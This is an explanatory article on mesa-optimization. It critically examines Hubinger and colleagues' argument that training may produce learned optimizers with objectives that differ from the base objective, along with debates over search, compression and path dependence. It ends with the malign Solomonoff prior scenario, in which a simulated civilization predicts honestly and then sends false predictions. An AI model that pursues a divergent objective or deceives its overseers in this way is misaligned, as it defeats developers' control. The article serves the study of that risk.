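# Mesa-optimization and the assumption that training searches over algorithms

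## Two readings of how a neural network is trained

Mesa-optimization is AI safety researchers' term for when one optimization process produces a machine-learning system that runs another. Training adjusts a neural network until it scores well on some measure. The resulting network might do its task by comparing options and picking those that rate highly on a measure of its own. If the two measures differ, the network could work competently towards something its developers never asked for.

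Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimization" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and made the case for taking the possibility seriously. In outline, they argue that training searches a large space of algorithms for compact ones that score well, and that because an optimizer is a compact way to score well on varied tasks, training will tend to find optimizers, whose objectives may differ from the one used in training. In practice, developers train a single network through a very long series of small changes, which looks rather different from a search through algorithms. Some researchers think this is only a difference in description, while others think much of the argument depends on it.

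### One step of gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input encoded as numbers, such as an image or text, combines those numbers with the parameters through successive layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs numbers. Changing the parameters changes which function the network computes. Developers set the parameters with an automated procedure, usually some form of gradient descent, rather than by hand. The procedure adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a formula the developers choose to measure how badly the outputs do on the training data.

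The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly while the others stayed put. A gradient step moves every parameter a little way against its slope:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ is all the parameters at step t, L is the loss, ∇L(θₜ) is its gradient at those parameters, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size.

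The smallest possible network has a single parameter w and turns an input x into the output w × x. In this example, the training data contain one input, 2, with desired output 6, and the loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1, the output is 2, the loss is 16, and the slope of the loss is 4(2w − 6) = −16, so the loss falls as w rises. With a learning rate of 0.05, w goes up by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 to 1.8, and the loss drops to 5.76. The slope at 1.8 is −9.6, so the next step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Further steps bring w ever closer to 3, where the loss is zero.

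At each step, the procedure used only the slope at the current value of w to change that value slightly. It never tried w = 5 or w = −40 to compare the results. Training a large network follows the same rule, except that billions of parameters change at once and developers normally estimate the slopes from a small random batch of data, which makes the path wobble.

### Optimized, and optimizing

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it internally searches a space of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no algorithm. Its designer did the optimizing earlier, by looking through possible tools for one that would hold water. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers, in general, are also optimized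 without being optimizers.

A network could nonetheless run an optimization algorithm. For instance, it could predict the outcomes of several plans and act on the one with the best predicted outcome. There would then be two optimizers. The base optimizer is the training process, usually gradient descent, and the base objective is the loss or reward it uses to score the network. The learned algorithm is whatever computation the trained network carries out. A learned algorithm that is itself an optimizer, in the strict sense above, is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa*, "below", is used as the opposite of *meta*, "above"), and the objective it uses in its own search is its mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network running a certain kind of algorithm, not to a small agent inside it.

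Programmers write the base objective, or at least train a model to supply it, whereas the mesa-objective is whatever objective training arrived at that gave good performance. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the mesa-objective to agree with the base objective, while outer alignment is the problem of getting the base objective to agree with what the programmers want. In a toy example from the same paper, an agent earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training happens to be red, so reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward. In new mazes with blue doors and some red objects, the agent might skilfully navigate to the red objects.

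In a 2021 interview, Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, objected to Evan Hubinger, roughly, that the insistence on internal structure seems odd because the loss depends only on a network's outputs. Hubinger agreed that current training works mostly on behaviour. But he said that one cannot tell from behaviour on the training data whether a network searches for ways to reach an objective or gets the same results from a collection of rules of thumb, and the two kinds of network may act very differently on unfamiliar inputs. His example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. It looked very much as if it was trying to win, but Hubinger guessed that it mostly ran heuristics.

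If the data fit both kinds of network equally well, which one training produces depends on the inductive biases of the training process, meaning its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others when the data allow both. The forecast of mesa-optimizers therefore depends heavily on what sort of process training is. The 2019 definitions are not quite neutral on this point. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they "search through a space of possible parameters", but "search" only loosely describes what happened to w.

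### Selection and control

Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, replied to the paper that "optimization" covers two things that are better kept apart.

Demski's model example of selection is simulated annealing, a standard method for hard optimization problems. The algorithm constructs a candidate (a full set of network weights, say), measures how good it is, and tries again, sometimes accepting a worse candidate early on to avoid getting stuck. After many rounds it outputs a single choice. It can construct any candidate in the space and score each one directly. Trying one candidate doesn't change how good the next one is, and bad candidates waste only computing time.

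A heat-seeking missile is a prime example of control. It has sensors and can steer, but it has only one flight, so it cannot try a path, see the result and start again. Every turn affects which turns remain possible afterwards, and full feedback arrives too late to use. The missile's performance is also harder to measure. One can judge simulated annealing by comparing its final output with a random candidate, but the missile's target is small only relative to all the paths the missile might have taken, which nobody can observe.

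By this classification, the 2019 definition of an optimizer covers selection but not control, and Demski was not sure that was right. The definition excludes the bottle cap, which seems harmless, but it also excludes plants, which achieve complicated things in complicated environments without any apparent representation of a target. It probably excludes guided missiles too. A missile may use a simple model of the world to track its target, but if it computes its steering from fixed formulas, it does no search and so has no mesa-objective. A chess program fits both categories. From the outside it is a controller, because it gets one attempt at each game and every move counts, but internally it performs selection by considering many moves and scoring each one.

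A co-author of the 2019 paper, commenting under *Selection vs Control*, explained why the definition was restricted to systems that search. Such a system will keep choosing outputs that score well on its objective even when the input is very unusual, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. The commenter had "fairly low confidence" in this, and added that a purely behavioural definition would be better because behaviour is what causes harm, but the group had not found one. The restriction is a weakness in the framework, since a controller that stayed competent in unfamiliar settings could pursue the wrong thing without meeting the definition.

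Demski's distinction between selection and control is not sharp either. Demski tried several ways to make it exact and found a counterexample to each. Perfect feedback can't define selection, because a thermostat that reads the temperature perfectly is still a controller. The criterion that only the final result matters comes closer, but it fits natural selection poorly, and Demski considers natural selection an obvious case of selection. The post ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis more than two kinds of object, and Demski admits to still being confused. Gradient descent is one of the awkward cases, which Demski classed as selection but people still argue about. When *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (Raymond Douglas, 2026) listed it among selective processes, one reader objected that it has no pool of candidates, and another answered that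 it selects among possible local steps.

### The same question at two levels

Another commenter on Demski's post pointed out that the training process and the network it produces can each be selection or control, and need not be the same type. For example, a person who selects among designs can build a thermostat, which is a controller. Reinforcement learning, which the commenter classes as control, can produce a system that does selection by searching for the plan with the highest expected value.

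Gradient descent might therefore produce a network that searches, even though it only adjusts the network in small steps and never compares two candidates. Conversely, training that selects among candidates need not produce a program that searches. If someone generated millions of random programs and kept the best tic-tac-toe player, the process would be pure selection, but the winner could easily be a list of fixed replies, since simple rules are enough for perfect play.

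So neither answer logically determines the other. The mesa-optimization argument is an attempt to predict what trained networks will contain from a description of how training works, so it needs a further premise about which algorithms training favours. There are two competing views of which algorithms those are.

### The search reading and the local-adjustment reading

On the search reading, training picks an algorithm from a large space by its score and simplicity, and the route hardly matters. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) proposes that deep learning succeeds because it performs a tractable search for simple algorithms built from reusable parts. People who hold this view are making a claim about where training ends up, and don't think gradient descent lists programs and tests them one by one. Furman grants that gradient descent is "nothing like enumerative search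 over discrete programs" and that it has only local information.

Furman's leading example is a small network that learned to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap round as hours do on a clock. It first memorized its training examples and did no better than chance on the rest. Much later, when the training loss was already close to its minimum, it began to answer nearly all the unseen examples correctly. Researchers who examined its parameters found a compact method based on trigonometry. Furman presents the general claim as a hypothesis and says such cases do not establish a consistent bias towards simplicity.

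In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (2022) describes much the same picture and calls it low path dependence. Perhaps a network has so many parameters that training can reach essentially any solution with minimal loss, and it then settles on the simplest one, with simplicity defined by its inductive biases. One could then predict the outcome from the data and that definition of simplicity, without knowing the history of the particular run.

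On the local-adjustment reading, training repeatedly modifies one existing network, so what the network becomes depends on what it already was. The main support for this view is the update rule, which uses the gradient only at the current parameters. For example, suppose the toy network has a second parameter, so that its output is a × b × x. If b is zero, a small change to a has no effect on the output, so the slope for a is zero and a stays where it is until b has moved. Similarly, the next training step can improve a mechanism that already half works, but it may have no way to improve one with no working part. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists several rival views, including a related one about reinforcement learning in which reward "chisels" context-dependent patterns of thought into a system.

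Hubinger calls this high path dependence. Predicting the outcome then requires asking what internal structure has to exist before a given algorithm can form, how long the path to it is, and how much each step improves performance. As evidence, he cites separate fine-tuning runs of BERT, an early language model, on exactly the same data, some of which generalized in completely different ways. He also cites reinforcement learning, where identical set-ups succeed on one run and fail on the next. People who hold this reading can accept that training favours high scores, and even that it leans somewhat towards simplicity, but they think one can't work out the result from those two facts without considering the path.

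The difference between the two readings is smaller than it first appears, because a local process can end at the same point wherever it starts. In the one-parameter example, w approaches 3 from any initial value, so a procedure that never compared two candidates ends where an exhaustive search would have. In the two-parameter network, trained on the same example in small enough steps, the result depends on the starting point. If a and b both start at zero, both slopes are zero and the loss stays at 36. If they start out equal and positive, they reach two positive numbers with product 3, and if they start out equal and negative, they reach two negative numbers with product 3. The networks from these last two runs give the same output for every input but have different parameters. So runs that produce the same behaviour may still differ in their internal workings, and whether a network is a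 mesa-optimizer depends, by definition, on its internal workings.

Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence in 2022, but he considered both possibilities very much live and allowed for a continuum between them. Newer work uses the word "selection" in another sense, which fits either reading. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters in its first phase of training, and that later training draws out and refines one of them. The candidates for selection are patterns that earlier adjustments created within a single network.

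Hubinger and colleagues describe training in both ways. They say the base optimizer searches for and selects algorithms, and they also ask whether a local process could reach a mesa-optimizer at all. Pointing out that gradient descent is not literally a search therefore does not refute their argument. The remaining question is which steps of the argument would still hold for a process that only adjusts what is already there, and which hold only if training in effect compares whole algorithms and keeps the simplest one that scores well.

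## The argument from search and compression, premise by premise

Hubinger and colleagues spread their case over several pages and never number its steps. It comes to five premises:

1. Training picks among many algorithms by score, and the score and the biases of the training process settle the outcome.
2. Diverse tasks need complex policies, a policy being a rule for what to do in each situation.
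3. The search favours short descriptions.
4. The shortest description of such a policy is an optimizer plus an objective.
5. Many objectives score equally well in training, and most of them differ from the base objective.

Premises 1 to 4 imply that training on diverse tasks will tend to produce a mesa-optimizer. Premise 5 is that the mesa-objective will probably not match the base objective, mainly because training scores a network's outputs, not its objective. Someone could accept the first four premises and reject the fifth, for example because they expect varied enough training data to rule out every objective except the base objective.

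The other premises depend on premise 1 more than their wording suggests. A preference for short descriptions can determine whether training produces a short algorithm or a long one only if training could have produced either. Likewise, we can predict the result by counting the objectives that fit the training data only if training is roughly equally likely to produce each of them.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* presents the argument more cautiously than a five-sentence summary can. It uses "hypothesize" at several steps, offers theoretical considerations instead of examples, and predicts mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

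### From daemons to mesa-optimizers

The idea that one optimizer might produce another is older than the paper, and evolution was its standard example. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*, Wei Dai raised a similar idea on the SL4 mailing list on 31 December 2003, in a thread called "'friendly' humans?". The name "optimization daemon" comes from a page on Arbital, a reference site for AI alignment. The page probably dates from 2016.

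Arbital's *Optimization daemons* describes how a system that is optimized very hard may become an optimizer itself. Natural selection optimized DNA until, in one case, the DNA specified a brain that could pursue goals by reasoning about consequences. At first, those goals were aligned with reproduction. Then humans began sharing what they had learned, their abilities grew very quickly, and pursuing their goals no longer reliably spread their genes. In Arbital's terms, humans are daemons of natural selection. The page also says that daemons would not arise if the optimization were too weak to create one, or if the system were too limited to contain one, such as a three-layer network with no loops and fewer than a trillion neurons.

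This account depends on how much optimization there is and how general the system is. Short descriptions play no part in it.

Jessica Taylor wrote two posts about daemons in February 2017 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. *Subsystem Alignment* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) treats daemons as one of several ways in which the parts of an agent can work against each other. It argues that people who don't know how to solve a problem often search a rich space of possible solutions, and if the problem is rich enough and the search strong enough, the solution may itself be optimizing something. The version now on MIRI's website uses the 2019 paper's vocabulary and also argues that a mesa-optimizer's objective will tend to be easier to pursue than the original one, because repeating the whole original search would be pointless.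 For example, if the base optimizer's objective is to get pizza, the mesa-optimizer's may be to knead dough.

Garrabrant also co-wrote the 2019 paper, which was meant to replace the word "daemon" because that word made the phenomenon sound too much like a person. The paper defined the idea more strictly and gave reasons why training might favour an optimizer over something else that scores well. Those reasons are premises 2 to 4.

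Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an example. To a first approximation, they write, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and its relatives'. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out heuristics that evolution has tuned. Humans also search for ways to reach goals, so they can do things with no precedent in evolution, such as building computers. But people mostly don't care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. Evolution would be the base optimizer, and human brains would be mesa-optimizers with an objective of their own.

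*Risks from Learned Optimization* offers evolution as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but says in a footnote that it does not expect the analogy "to live up to intense scrutiny". In the 2021 AXRP interview, Hubinger called humans a "relatively non-central" example of mesa-optimization and warned that it is easy to go astray by thinking too much about them. He still thought they deserved attention because they are the only known case of such a process producing a highly intelligent system. Popular accounts have been less cautious with the analogy. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), for example, begins its explanation with evolution.

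An existence proof shows that something can happen, but premises 1 to 4 are about what tends to happen. The paper also points out a difference between evolution and gradient descent that matters for premise 3. Evolution selects strings of DNA, which specify a brain only indirectly. This favors compact brain designs, since a limited genome has to specify a great deal of structure. Gradient descent sets every parameter directly, so it has no such "information funnel". Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, makes the same observation about what he calls the genomic bottleneck. The best-known mesa-optimizer therefore arose under a pressure for compactness that ordinary network training lacks, so it is weak evidence that networks are under the same pressure.

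### Tasks that reward searching on the spot

Some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, give an optimizer no advantage because fixed replies are enough. But chess has so many positions that most games soon reach one nobody has seen before. In 2019 the best programs for chess, Go and shogi combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that if a plain network could learn to play chess well, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

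"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that doing well at a task always requires a minimum amount of optimization, meaning narrowing down the possible policies. This narrowing can happen during training or while the network runs. Heuristics learned in training have to work for every case the network might meet, while a search at run time only has to find a good action for the current case. A network that searches can also adapt to a new case immediately, whereas training can correct the network only afterwards.

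The generalization argument develops premise 2 and concerns only the score. On diverse enough tasks, an algorithm that searches should score higher than one that doesn't.

Readers of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of the paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, disputed the chess example. One commenter expected that with enough capacity and training, a large bundle of learned heuristics could play chess well without any search, and suggested that DeepMind's AlphaZero might already do so with its tree search switched off. One of the authors replied that he believed AlphaZero without tree search played at about International Master level, which is very good but not superhuman, and that he suspected the network itself did some searching. The commenter still thought heuristics alone could reach any level of performance.

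Another reader then proposed a game in which that seems false. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and after each turn the hash function SHA-256 replaces the string with one that looks random. After ten turns, the first bit of the result decides the winner. Hashing leaves no useful pattern for a heuristic to exploit, so a player apparently has to try out continuations. The commenter agreed and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted having no definition of them. Tic-tac-toe and the hashing game are clear cases at opposite ends, but nobody in the exchange could say where most real tasks fall between them.

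The commenter also pointed out that search generalizes well only if the system can identify its options, predict their outcomes and evaluate those outcomes. AlphaZero had the rules of the game built in, so its look-ahead was always accurate. The systems that played Dota 2 and StarCraft had no built-in simulator to search with. Their developers did not use AlphaZero's method, and training seems to have done most of the optimization. A network that had to learn its own model of the world might search skilfully but rely on wrong predictions. This counts against the generalization argument, which assumes that search remains useful in the situations where a learned model is least reliable.

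### A toy model of the trade-off

Hubinger and colleagues express the generalization argument as a short formula. They measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities, so finding a policy as good as the best of 1,024 takes ten bits.

An environment consists of N different instances, each of which needs a completely distinct policy. The base optimizer has P bits to spend in total, a quantity roughly proportional to the number of training steps. It can spend some of them on building an optimizer into the learned algorithm. An inner optimizer that contributes x bits in each instance costs f(x) bits to build. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning heuristics, and because the instances have nothing in common, that effort divides among them. Each instance gets (P − f(x))/N bits from tuning. It also gets all x bits from the inner optimizer, which works afresh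 on whichever instance comes up. The base optimizer then chooses x to maximize the total:

(P − f(x))/N + x

Raising x by a small amount adds that amount to every instance. It also takes f′(x) times that amount out of the training budget, where f′(x) is the slope of f(x), but each instance loses only one Nth of this. So raising x is worthwhile until f′(x) = N or the budget runs out.

The paper does not specify f. Suppose that P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², so that each extra bit of inner optimization takes more optimization power than the one before. The slope of f is then 2x, and the best x is N/2 as long as x² is no more than 10,000.

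| Instances (N) | Best x | Bits spent building the optimizer | Total bits per instance | Total with no inner optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

With ten instances, inner optimization improves the total by only a quarter of one per cent. With a hundred, the best choice is to spend a quarter of the training budget on inner optimization, which improves the total by 25 per cent. With a thousand, the best x exceeds the budget of 100, so all of the training effort goes into building the optimizer, and the total is ten times what tuning heuristics alone would achieve.

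*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls this "simply a toy model" with many questionable assumptions. The one that matters most for the dispute about training is that the base optimizer can choose x freely. The formula expresses premise 1 by taking the best of all values of x. With f(x) = x², a process that could only increase x in small steps from zero would reach the same answer, because each step would raise the total until it got there. But the result can differ if any inner optimizer takes 400 bits before it does anything, so that f(x) = 400 + x² for every x above zero. With N = 100, a free choice still lands on x = 50, for a total of 121 bits against 100 without inner optimization. For a process that moves in small steps, the total would first fall to 96 and would not get back to 100 until x passed about 4.2, so the process might never start. The paper raises this possibility under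 the name of reachability, but the formula has no term for it.

The model also assumes that the instances have nothing in common. One reader observed that language models seem to be a counterexample, since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, did well on many different tasks with a single way of predicting text. If one set of heuristics served every instance equally well, the tuning effort would no longer be divided by N. The total in the example would be 10,000 − x² + x, and the best x would be half a bit, however many instances there were. So a large number of tasks creates a pull towards inner optimization only if the tasks lack shared structure.

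The paper's third assumption is that building an optimizer takes about the same effort in any environment, because optimization is a general algorithm. The commenter who had disputed the chess example called an early wording of this "blatantly false". Practical search depends on exploiting the structure of a particular problem. Finding the longest route through a network of points, for example, is very hard in general but easy when the links run one way and never loop back. One of the paper's authors conceded that the effort varies, but expected it to vary less than the amount of optimization that different environments need. The commenter had the opposite intuition, and they did not resolve the disagreement. It matters because if the effort grew in proportion to N, the two Ns would cancel, and a more diverse environment would not raise the best x.

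Training is also hard to measure in bits, where each bit is one halving of the search space. One reader asked how many times gradient descent halves that space. Another suggested finding the share of all parameter settings whose loss is at least as low as the trained network's, then counting the halvings needed to reach that share. This measures how unusual the final network is, but it depends only on the final loss, so two training processes that reached the same loss by entirely different routes would have applied the same number of bits.

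### The case from compression

The compression argument consists of premises 3 and 4, and it would still have force if search gave no advantage in score. A program that looks ahead and picks the move leading to the best position, by some measure, is short and covers every chess position, whereas a list of the right move for each position would be impossibly long. Hubinger and colleagues write that, from the base optimizer's perspective, a mesa-optimizer is a highly compressed version of whatever policy it ends up carrying out. If training favours short descriptions, it should favour a procedure for finding good actions over a list of them.

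Compression needs some regularity. Chess, Go and shogi have very many positions, but one high-level strategy works across all of them. A classifier that has to learn random labels has nothing to compress, so it would gain nothing from being an optimizer. Hubinger said in the AXRP interview that an optimizer takes up much less space than a lookup table but is slower, because it has to work out each answer.

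The generalization and compression arguments are easy to confuse, since both start from complex policies and lead to an optimizer. Their implications differ when the training data contain only one case. "Risks from Learned Optimization" notes that a base optimizer with a strong enough preference for short programs might produce a general maze-solver after training on a single long maze. The generalization argument gives no reason to expect that, because memorized turns would score just as well. Conversely, a base optimizer with no preference for short programs might still produce an optimizer if new cases kept arriving and searching handled them better.

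The compression and generalization arguments therefore depend on different evidence. If training is not biased toward short descriptions, premise 3 is false, but the generalization argument is unaffected. If heuristics transfer well to new cases, the generalization argument loses most of its force, but a training process biased toward short descriptions might still select an optimizer.

The paper is confident about premise 3 in one place and doubtful in another. Hubinger and colleagues say that almost all base optimizers would "almost certainly" have some simplicity bias. They attribute it to the penalties and constraints that developers impose on parameters, and to the network's architecture and limited size. None of these is obviously a preference for short descriptions. For example, a network with small parameter values may not have a short description.

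*Risks from Learned Optimization* expresses doubt about the argument when it discusses base optimizers. If a hypothetical base optimizer looked for the program with the shortest source code that solves a task, it is "more plausible" that the program would be an optimizer. For realistic base optimizers, it is "less clear to what extent mesa-optimizers will be selected ...". This is a large concession, because the compression argument is strongest for a process that nobody uses to train networks. The paper acknowledges this, then lists factors, including reachability, that could push real training either way.

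Premise 4 has a similar gap, because how short a description is depends on the language it is written in. In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan asked Hubinger which languages make optimizers simple and whether, for example, they are simple when a network is measured by the size of its parameters or by its number of layers. Hubinger said he didn't know. He thought that even a plain network could implement a bare-bones search, and that depth helps because later layers can refine options that earlier layers produce. He also thought that search is simple when measured by the length of the shortest program that implements it. But he had no strong results showing that search is simple for a neural network, because nobody understood the inductive biases of training well enough.

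The last part of premise 4, "plus an objective", is also an assumption. In a footnote, "Risks from Learned Optimization" assumes that search provides enough structure for a coherent objective, but says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. The commenter on the forum version doubted that capable systems would divide neatly into an objective and a set of capabilities. Humans don't seem to divide that way. Someone may set out to raise a family and later decide to devote their life to public service, and it is hard to name one objective they were optimizing throughout. The commenter allowed that a trained network like that could still be dangerous, but premise 5 would be harder to apply to it because it would have no single mesa-objective to compare with the base objective.

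The paper also makes an argument that doesn't depend on compression. Many tasks involve predicting people, and people often optimize. The authors suggest that a system that can reason about optimization could probably reuse the same machinery to do its own optimizing. One reader tested this step by substituting other activities for optimization. A system that can reason about photosynthesis can't photosynthesize as a result. Arithmetic is a better parallel, though the reader suspected that reasoning about arithmetic in the abstract and doing sums take different machinery. In a stronger version of the argument, a network learns to imitate human judgement and comes to work like a human reasoner, which includes having goals. One author called even this version "a pretty speculative argument" and agreed that it probably doesn't apply to most objectives.

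### Stronger versions

Later writers were less cautious. John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, quotes the compression passage from the 2019 paper under the heading "Compression Is Favored By Default". Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether realistic base optimizers favor compression, but Wentworth says that training "implicitly selects for compactness". His reason is that if a policy needs fewer of a network's parameters, the others can take any value, so more parameter settings produce that policy and training is more likely to find it. In an earlier comment, which Vendrov quotes, Wentworth concluded that one can "probably rule out" a trained system made of many separate computations, each triggered by particular situations, insofar as such a system is much less compact than a search process with a simple objective.

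Jacob Cannell went further still in a reply to Wentworth, describing modern machine learning as an increasingly general search over programs. He thought it "nearly tautological" that sufficiently trained systems would contain search algorithms, since the space of programs includes them and they are often useful. This argument rests almost entirely on premise 1. Training doesn't necessarily find an algorithm just because it is in the space and would be useful.

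Wentworth also changed what premise 4 is about. He thought critics were picturing an optimizer that lists complete plans and discards the bad ones, which would be very inefficient. People planning a trip to the shops instead look for a free slot in the calendar, choose a shop near wherever they will be, and remember that frozen food has to go home straight afterwards. He uses "general-purpose search" to mean any process that can take a problem from a broad class and return a plan that solves it. Solving a large problem usually involves solving smaller ones, so a single planner that accepts any goal can be reused for each one, which would make it more compact than a planner with one goal built in.

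This makes it more plausible that a network would contain a search, because the search can be efficient. It also weakens the inference to premise 5, because a planner that accepts any goal has no mesa-objective of its own. The network's behaviour then depends on whatever supplies the goals.

Vendrov had published his criticism of the compression argument two days before Wentworth's post. In his reply to that post, he maintained that the argument was wrong for the networks of the time. He still rejected premise 3, because he did not think gradient descent favours short descriptions. But the points about efficient planning and reusable methods had moved him "substantially" towards expecting trained networks to search internally, which brought him closer to the paper's conclusion.

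## Searching directly for the shortest program

If a procedure examined whole programs and preferred short ones, Premise 1 would be literally true, because the procedure could consider any program, however different from the last one. This idealized case shows how much the other premises establish when every program is reachable.

### Length, weight and running time

Fix a programming language in which every program is a string of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops:

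K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : p prints x }

Here ℓ(p) is the number of bits in program p. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of results would print them.

The Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior, gives each program p a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ(p), where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. A program that is ten bits shorter than another therefore has 1,024 times its weight. The probability of a string is proportional to the total weight of the programs that print it. To predict what follows 0101, for example, one compares the total weight of the programs that print 01010 with that of the programs that print 01011, as Mark Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

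These definitions ignore running time. A program that repeats a step 10¹⁰⁰ times can be shorter than one that repeats it some arbitrary 50-digit number of times, because 10¹⁰⁰ is easier to write down. Levin's complexity, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of the running time t(p):

Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p) : p prints x }

Doubling the running time therefore costs one bit.

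All three measures depend on the language. Switching languages changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other, but that constant can be large. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) proves the stronger result that any assignment of positive probabilities to a finite set of hypotheses matches, to within a factor of two, a preference for short descriptions in some suitably chosen code. The code gives shorter codewords to more probable hypotheses. So the claim that training prefers short programs predicts nothing unless it specifies the language.

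### One long maze

In Hubinger and colleagues' single-maze example, a program receives the maze and must output a path from start to finish. They give no numbers, so suppose the path passes 1,000 junctions with three ways on at each. A program that memorizes the path needs 1,000 × log₂ 3, or about 1,585 bits, to record the choices. Suppose a general path-finder, which explores the maze from the start until it reaches the finish, takes 600 bits. Both programs score perfectly on the only maze in training, but the path-finder is about 985 bits shorter, so the Solomonoff prior gives it about 2⁹⁸⁵ times the weight.

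The list gets longer as the maze grows, while the path-finder stays the same length. With these numbers, the list is shorter for mazes of up to 378 junctions, and the path-finder is shorter beyond that. A different language would move the crossover point, but in any language the path-finder will be shorter if the maze is long enough and its turns have no pattern.

Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that penalizing description length will favour mesa-optimizers and that penalizing running time will disfavour them. In the maze, the effect of a time penalty depends on its form. Suppose the memorized list takes 1,000 steps to print and the path-finder visits a million cells, at one step each:

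| How the procedure scores programs | Memorized list | Path-finder | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 1,585 | 600 | Path-finder |
| Length plus log₂ of steps (Levin) | 1,595 | 620 | Path-finder |
| Length plus one bit per 1,000 steps | 1,586 | 1,600 | Memorized list |
| Length, with a limit of 100,000 steps | 1,585 | excluded | Memorized list |

Levin's penalty reduces the path-finder's 985-bit lead by only about ten bits. Either a penalty proportional to running time or a hard limit on running time reverses the result.

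The logarithmic term penalizes blind search much more heavily. A program that tried all 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of turns one by one might need that many attempts. The logarithm of 3¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 1,585, the same as the length of the memorized list, so blind search has no advantage over memorizing the answer. The path-finder does better because it uses the layout of the maze and never has to explore the same cell twice.

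Sorting is a similar case. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* suggests that the shortest sorting program is probably bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. For 20 items that takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ shuffles on average, which would add 61 bits to its Levin complexity. A sensible sorting program could be 50 bits longer and still have a lower Levin complexity. So selecting for length alone can favour even absurd searches, while selecting for low Levin complexity favours a search only if it exploits some structure in the problem.

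### Programs that contain civilizations

In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some of the short programs in the universal prior may contain civilizations with their own aims. This would be a strange version of the problem in premise 5, where a program scores well in training but serves some other objective.

Suppose someone uses the prior to predict what a camera will record, and bases important decisions on the predictions. One program that fits the data simulates our universe and reads off the camera's recordings. The laws of physics may be short, but the program must also specify where the camera is, which could take many bits. Another program simulates a different simple universe, in which intelligent life evolves. Its inhabitants discover that their physics is simple and conclude that a program containing them has significant weight in predictions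 made elsewhere with the prior. If they want to influence those predictions, they can work out what the camera will record and reproduce it in some easily read feature of their own universe. After a long run of correct predictions, they can send a false one when an important decision depends on it.

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu roughly estimates the length of a program that simulates a universe with intelligent life. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a simple rule, fits into as few as 6 bytes in a suitable language. Adding a starting pattern and a rule for reading off the output brings Xu's estimate to about 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000. Xu estimates that the information identifying the predictor's situation takes a million bytes or more, and any program that fits the data must account for that information somehow. The simulated universe would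 therefore add little to the total length.

The inhabitants can also ignore most possible targets. If they care about only one in a million to one in a billion universes, and one in a thousand decisions, they can concentrate their efforts by a factor of 10⁹ to 10¹², which is worth 30 to 40 bits.

Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and then cheats need not be longer than one that only predicts honestly. The program contains laws of physics and a rule for reading off an output. The cheating follows from what the inhabitants decide to do, so the program needs no instruction to cheat.

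Michael Cohen raised a more technical objection, which he and Christiano debated under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. The inhabitants can't observe which feature of their universe the program outputs, because nothing in their world depends on it. In Cohen's example, a small machine has 80 output instructions with three possibilities each, so the inhabitants would have to guess among 3⁸⁰ combinations, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. Christiano answered that they could ignore the output rules they couldn't control and cover many of the others at once, for instance by building enormous structures. The honest program has a similar difficulty, because it must pick out a camera that nobody designed to be easy for a program to find. Christiano thought this comparison overwhelmingly favoured the inhabitants, but Cohen maintained that no strategy could overcome their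 ignorance.

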